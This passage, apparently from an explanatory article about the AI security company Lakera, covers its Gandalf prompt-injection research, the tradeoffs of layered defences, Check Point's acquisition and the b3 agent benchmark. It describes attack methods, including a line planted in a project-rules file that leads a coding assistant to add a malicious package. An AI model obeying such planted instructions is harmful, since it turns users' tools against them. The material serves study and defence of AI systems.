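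The measured loss of usability from a defence depended heavily on which of these two sets they used. A filter that rarely blocked everyday questions could block many of the borderline ones. Defences written into the system prompt also made the model's answers to harmless questions shorter and changed their content, a harm that a count of blocked messages does not measure.

The first of the three strategies the researchers tested was narrowing the application. With GPT-4, players of the general chatbot solved 1.73 levels on average, compared with 1.37 for the topic chatbot and 1.28 for the summariser. The order was the same with the other two models.

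Combining defences also helped. The researchers ran the same attacks against a word filter, a second model acting as a checker and a strong system prompt. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, so each defence caught some that others missed. Players who reached the level combining all three had already beaten each one separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat that level, depending on the application. However, blocking a message whenever any one defence flags it makes the application harder for ordinary users to use, and the best rule usually lay between that and requiring all of them to flag it.

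The last strategy was to shut out anyone whose messages had triggered the defence too often. Attackers tend to fail several times before they succeed, so a limit of three blocked messages stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had caught on their own. The limit also locks out users who ask a few odd but legitimate questions, and it works only if an attacker cannot start a new session.

Pfister and colleagues warned against generalising from their results, which come from a game about one password. They had put more work into some defences than others, so the data do not show which type is best. They also constructed the longer user sessions artificially from single prompts. They did not test Lakera Guard, so the paper supports the idea of layered protection but does not show how good the company's product is.

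### Do aviation standards carry over?

Haber said at the 2023 launch that high standards become second nature when you build AI for aeroplanes and healthcare, and that "we need these same high standards applied in the enterprise". He has repeated the point on Lakera's website, adding finance to the list.

If he means careful engineering, he is right. On the Snyk podcast, he explained that an aircraft may fly only within the limits its makers have tested, and that they promise nothing outside them. A company can treat a chatbot the same way by deciding in advance what it is for, testing it on held-out data, and refusing all other uses. The narrower applications in *Gandalf the Red* were more secure, which is evidence that this works. Guard also resembles the input monitor in Daedalean's landing system, since both are separate components that check for inputs the main model should not handle.

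The statistical guarantee, however, does not cover inputs chosen to cause a failure, such as the adversarial attacks Haber raised in his 2020 talks. If a filter misses one attack in a thousand in testing, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each refusal and can reuse an attack that has worked.

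On the podcast, Podjarny raised the problem that ordinary tests cover a finite list of requirements, while an attacker can enter anything and the correct behaviour of an AI system is almost as open-ended. Haber answered that engineers should look at the whole application instead of the individual neurons, and limit the inputs it has to expect. He also conceded that nobody, including Lakera, could "solve AI security". The company offered a steady supply of new attack data, from Gandalf and from its customers, to keep improving the defence.

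That answer is sensible, but it departs from aviation practice. Daedalean froze its networks after training, whereas Guard is meant to keep changing. In Citi Ventures' 2025 interview *Securing Gen AI*, Haber said security products must be as "alive" as the systems and attackers around them. Under the W-shaped process, engineers would have to verify each retrained version again before anyone could rely on the old results.

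In the same interview, he said he and his colleagues had spent over a decade working out how to make AI satisfy "even the most stringent regulations out there". The company description that Swisspreneur published in 2025 goes further and credits the team with experience deploying AI "that can't fail", on the scale of a billion flight hours. Daedalean aimed for that standard but is not publicly known to have met it.

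## The 2025 sale to Check Point and Haber's role since

On 16 September 2025, Check Point (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Lakera. Check Point is an Israeli security company whose first product, launched in 1994, was a firewall, which filters traffic entering and leaving a network. It looked at more than 20 start-ups before choosing Lakera, according to Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*. Other established security firms were also buying AI start-ups. Earlier that month, F5 had bought CalypsoAI and Cato Networks had bought Aim Security, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*.

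### The price

Check Point did not disclose the price at first, and the $300 million in Calcalist's headline was an unattributed estimate. The sale closed on 22 October, as Check Point (2025) reported with its third-quarter results. In February 2026, Check Point (2026) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had paid "approximately $190 million net cash consideration", which is the amount after subtracting the cash Lakera already held.

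The filing does not explain the gap of about $110 million between the two figures. Lakera's own cash is unlikely to account for most of it, since the company had raised only $30 million in total. Check Point may have paid part of the price in shares or agreed to pay part of it later, or the estimate may have been too high. $190 million is the better figure because it comes from the buyer's accounts.

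That is a little over six times what investors had put into Lakera. The amount the founders received depends on their remaining stake and the terms they had agreed with investors.

Lakera accounted for about 70% of the $273 million that Check Point spent on acquisitions in 2025. It also cost more than the three companies Check Point bought the following February, which together cost about $150 million, according to SecurityWeek, citing Calcalist. Check Point could easily afford Lakera, as it spent $425 million buying back its own shares in the quarter when the sale closed.

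### What Check Point bought

Lakera's two main products by then were Lakera Guard, which protected AI applications while they ran, and Lakera Red, which red-teamed them before launch, attacking them with permission to find their weaknesses. Check Point also acquired the data from Gandalf and a research team with 11 PhDs. Check Point said Lakera would be the foundation of a "Global Center of Excellence for AI Security". According to Calcalist, the Zurich office was to become Check Point's research and development centre for AI security, alongside its existing centre in Tel Aviv.

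Check Point already sold tools that stop employees from leaking company data, including GenAI Protect. According to the automatic transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2025 Check Point Software Technologies Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, told investors in October that he wanted to cover employees' use of AI tools, the protection of AI applications and agents, and the continuous testing of models. Lakera mainly added the last two.

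The announcement described Lakera as "founded by AI experts from Google and Meta", and Calcalist and CyberScoop repeated this. That description fits only Rojas-Carulla, since Haber and Kraft came from Daedalean.

Lakera's investors valued the Gandalf data highly. Purushotham (2025), in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, wrote that Citi Ventures, which he heads, saw the company's own training data as a key advantage over its competitors. Check Point advertised "80 million-plus adversarial patterns" from the game. Calcalist called them "attack data points", which suggests that Check Point was counting individual attempts, not distinct methods of attack. Most attempts at such games fail. In a later version of Gandalf, fewer than 6% of the different attacks players tried succeeded. Failed attempts can still help train a filter.

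### The advertised accuracy

Check Point said Lakera's platform had a detection rate above 98%, a delay of less than 50 milliseconds and a false positive rate below 0.5%. CyberScoop reported these figures as company claims. The announcement does not describe the test data or name an outside evaluator.

A false positive is a harmless request that the filter flags as an attack. At a rate of 0.5%, the filter would flag up to 5,000 of every million harmless requests. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 requests in a million are attacks, a filter performing exactly at the advertised limits catches 980 of them and misses 20. It also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so roughly five out of six alarms are false. If 10,000 requests in the million are attacks, only about a third of the alarms are false.

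Small error rates also add up when an AI agent needs many checks to finish one job. If each of 50 checks has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 22%. The delay could reach 2.5 seconds if the checks run one after another.

Both accuracy figures also depend on the choice of test prompts, a problem that Lakera's own paper *Gandalf the Red* pointed out eight months earlier. If Check Point's 98% comes from a fixed list of known attacks, the paper's criticism of such tests applies to that figure.

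### Haber's position at Check Point

Haber was still Lakera's chief executive when Check Point announced the purchase. He said in the announcement that joining the larger company "allows us to accelerate and scale our mission globally". The Org now lists him as "VP AI Security (Lakera)", based in Zurich, but the biography on the same page and his contributor page at the security news site SC Media still describe him as Lakera's CEO. Neither page has a date. The vice-president title is probably current, since it fits Lakera's place inside a larger company and the biographies seem to predate the sale. It is unclear when he took it.

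In the SC Media biography, Haber writes that he spent "over 10 years" before Lakera building advanced and safety-critical AI systems in finance, healthcare and aerospace. His first full-time job in the field, at Soma Analytics, began seven years before he founded Lakera. Even counting from his 2012 internship at Deutsche Bank gives only about nine years.

Rojas-Carulla was still doing research under Lakera's name in October 2025, when he co-wrote the company's benchmark for AI agents.

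### Lakera's place in Check Point's products

Check Point has since replaced the Lakera product names with its own. In September 2025, CRN listed the products as Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. The copy of the announcement now on Check Point's website uses the names "Check Point AI Red Teaming" and "Check Point AI Agent Security".

On 17 November, less than a month after the sale closed, Check Point published a blog post about combining Lakera with CloudGuard WAF, its firewall for web applications. Such a firewall already inspects traffic between users and a website, so it is a convenient place to also check messages to a chatbot.

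In February 2026 Zafrir said Check Point's strategy for the year centred on securing its customers' use of AI. The same day, Check Point announced it had bought Cyata, whose software finds the AI agents running on an organisation's computers and online services and shows the risks they pose. Cyata's software complements Lakera's products because an organisation needs to know which agents it has before it can protect them.

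Check Point's brochure *AI Security for the Enterprise* (2026) presents red teaming, runtime protection and controls on employees' use of AI as parts of one product range. It promises that customers can "enforce policy without retraining models" and repeats the figure of less than 50 milliseconds. In July, Check Point announced that it would also offer AI security directly from its firewall, as Halperin (2026) reported in a Hebrew article whose title means "Check Point returns to its roots".

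### The benchmark for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the steps the model chooses, such as searching files or sending an email. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) compared how well the models inside such agents resist attack. Haber was not one of the seven authors, five of whom worked at Lakera and two at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

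Testing whole agents is difficult because each run can take a different course, so Bazinska and colleagues tested the model at a single moment, which they called a "threat snapshot". This works because a language model stores nothing between calls. The program sends it everything it needs each time, so a researcher can recreate any moment by sending the same text.

In one example, a programming assistant reads a file of project rules before it writes code, and an attacker adds a line telling the assistant to include a malicious software package. The researchers give the model the text it would receive at that point, with the altered file, and check whether it includes the package or plans to. They score each attack from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success.

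The benchmark, called b3, covers ten applications with three levels of defence. The first level has few security instructions. The second has stricter instructions and, where relevant, a larger amount of harmless material around the attack. The third uses the first level's instructions but also has the same model act as a judge that checks for attacks.

Lakera collected the attacks through a new game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker. In a closed trial, 947 players each attacked agents running on one of seven models, assigned at random. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones against all seven models and kept the seven best for each application and level, 210 in total. To test a new model, they run all 21 of an application's attacks at each of its three levels, repeating the test for a total of five runs per attack because a model's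 answers vary. The model's vulnerability is its average score over the resulting 3,150 runs.

The current version of the paper covers 34 models, some of them tested with and without reasoning, where the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning made most models safer, except for two of the smallest. With reasoning off, larger models were not meaningfully safer than smaller ones from the same family. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first, with reasoning on.

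More capable models generally resisted attacks better, but the two most capable ones tested, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. Models available only through their makers' services also did better than those with downloadable weights. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is not entirely fair, because the makers often add their own filters to their services.

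The choice of attacks may also favour some models. The researchers selected attacks that worked on the seven models in the game, but someone attacking a newer model would write attacks for it. They found that the ranking changed little when they selected the attacks differently, though the strength of the attacks mattered most. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the test, because Lakera published the code but withheld the strongest attacks to limit misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to them. The 210 withheld attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the published ones.

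Bazinska and colleagues did not measure how useful the models were at their normal work. They also left out external defences such as Lakera Guard, so b3 can help a developer choose a model but does not show how much protection a separate filter would add.

### Security in a layer outside the model

Haber thinks companies need that separate filter whichever model they choose. In a 2025 interview, Citi Ventures asked him how companies could safely use models such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek without knowing what data had gone into them. He answered that a security team should write its rules as a policy and have an external layer check every exchange with the model, so that the same policy would apply "regardless of which model powers the application".

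With this approach, a bank that replaces its chatbot's model every few months would not have to rebuild its ban on revealing account details each time. It would still have to test the new combination, and Haber agreed that red teaming both the model and the application before launch "remains critical". But he thinks the real protection comes from enforcing the lessons of those tests while the application runs.

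He again had a commercial interest in the answer, and his interviewer worked for one of Lakera's investors.

The b3 results are a reason not to rely on the outer filter alone. Any attack that gets past it still reaches the model, and models differ in how well they resist. A company that treated models as interchangeable because one policy covered them all would lose some protection.

Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, agrees that the safeguards belong outside the model but objects to screening what agents write. He argues that the safeguards should sit between the agent and the actions it tries to take (Zorz, 2026, *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*). An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, but to steal a file, the agent eventually has to send it somewhere. Assaraf, like Haber, sells software, so he isn't neutral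 either.

The objection applies most strongly to the first version of Lakera Guard, which screened prompts and answers. Haber had already described a broader approach in the Citi Ventures interview, where he said that a security layer for agents must track what data they access, what they decide and what they do. If an agent reads an email and then tries to forward it, the layer should judge that action in context and allow or block it.

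Judging the context is the hard part. A user may want an agent to forward an invoice to an accountant, but forwarding it to a stranger may be theft. Bazinska and colleagues wrote that whether an instruction is malicious depends heavily on its context. So although one policy can cover several models, it has to account for what each application is for and whom it serves. Some limits don't require this judgement. If an agent never has to send email, its developer can leave that function out so that no hidden instruction can make the agent use it.
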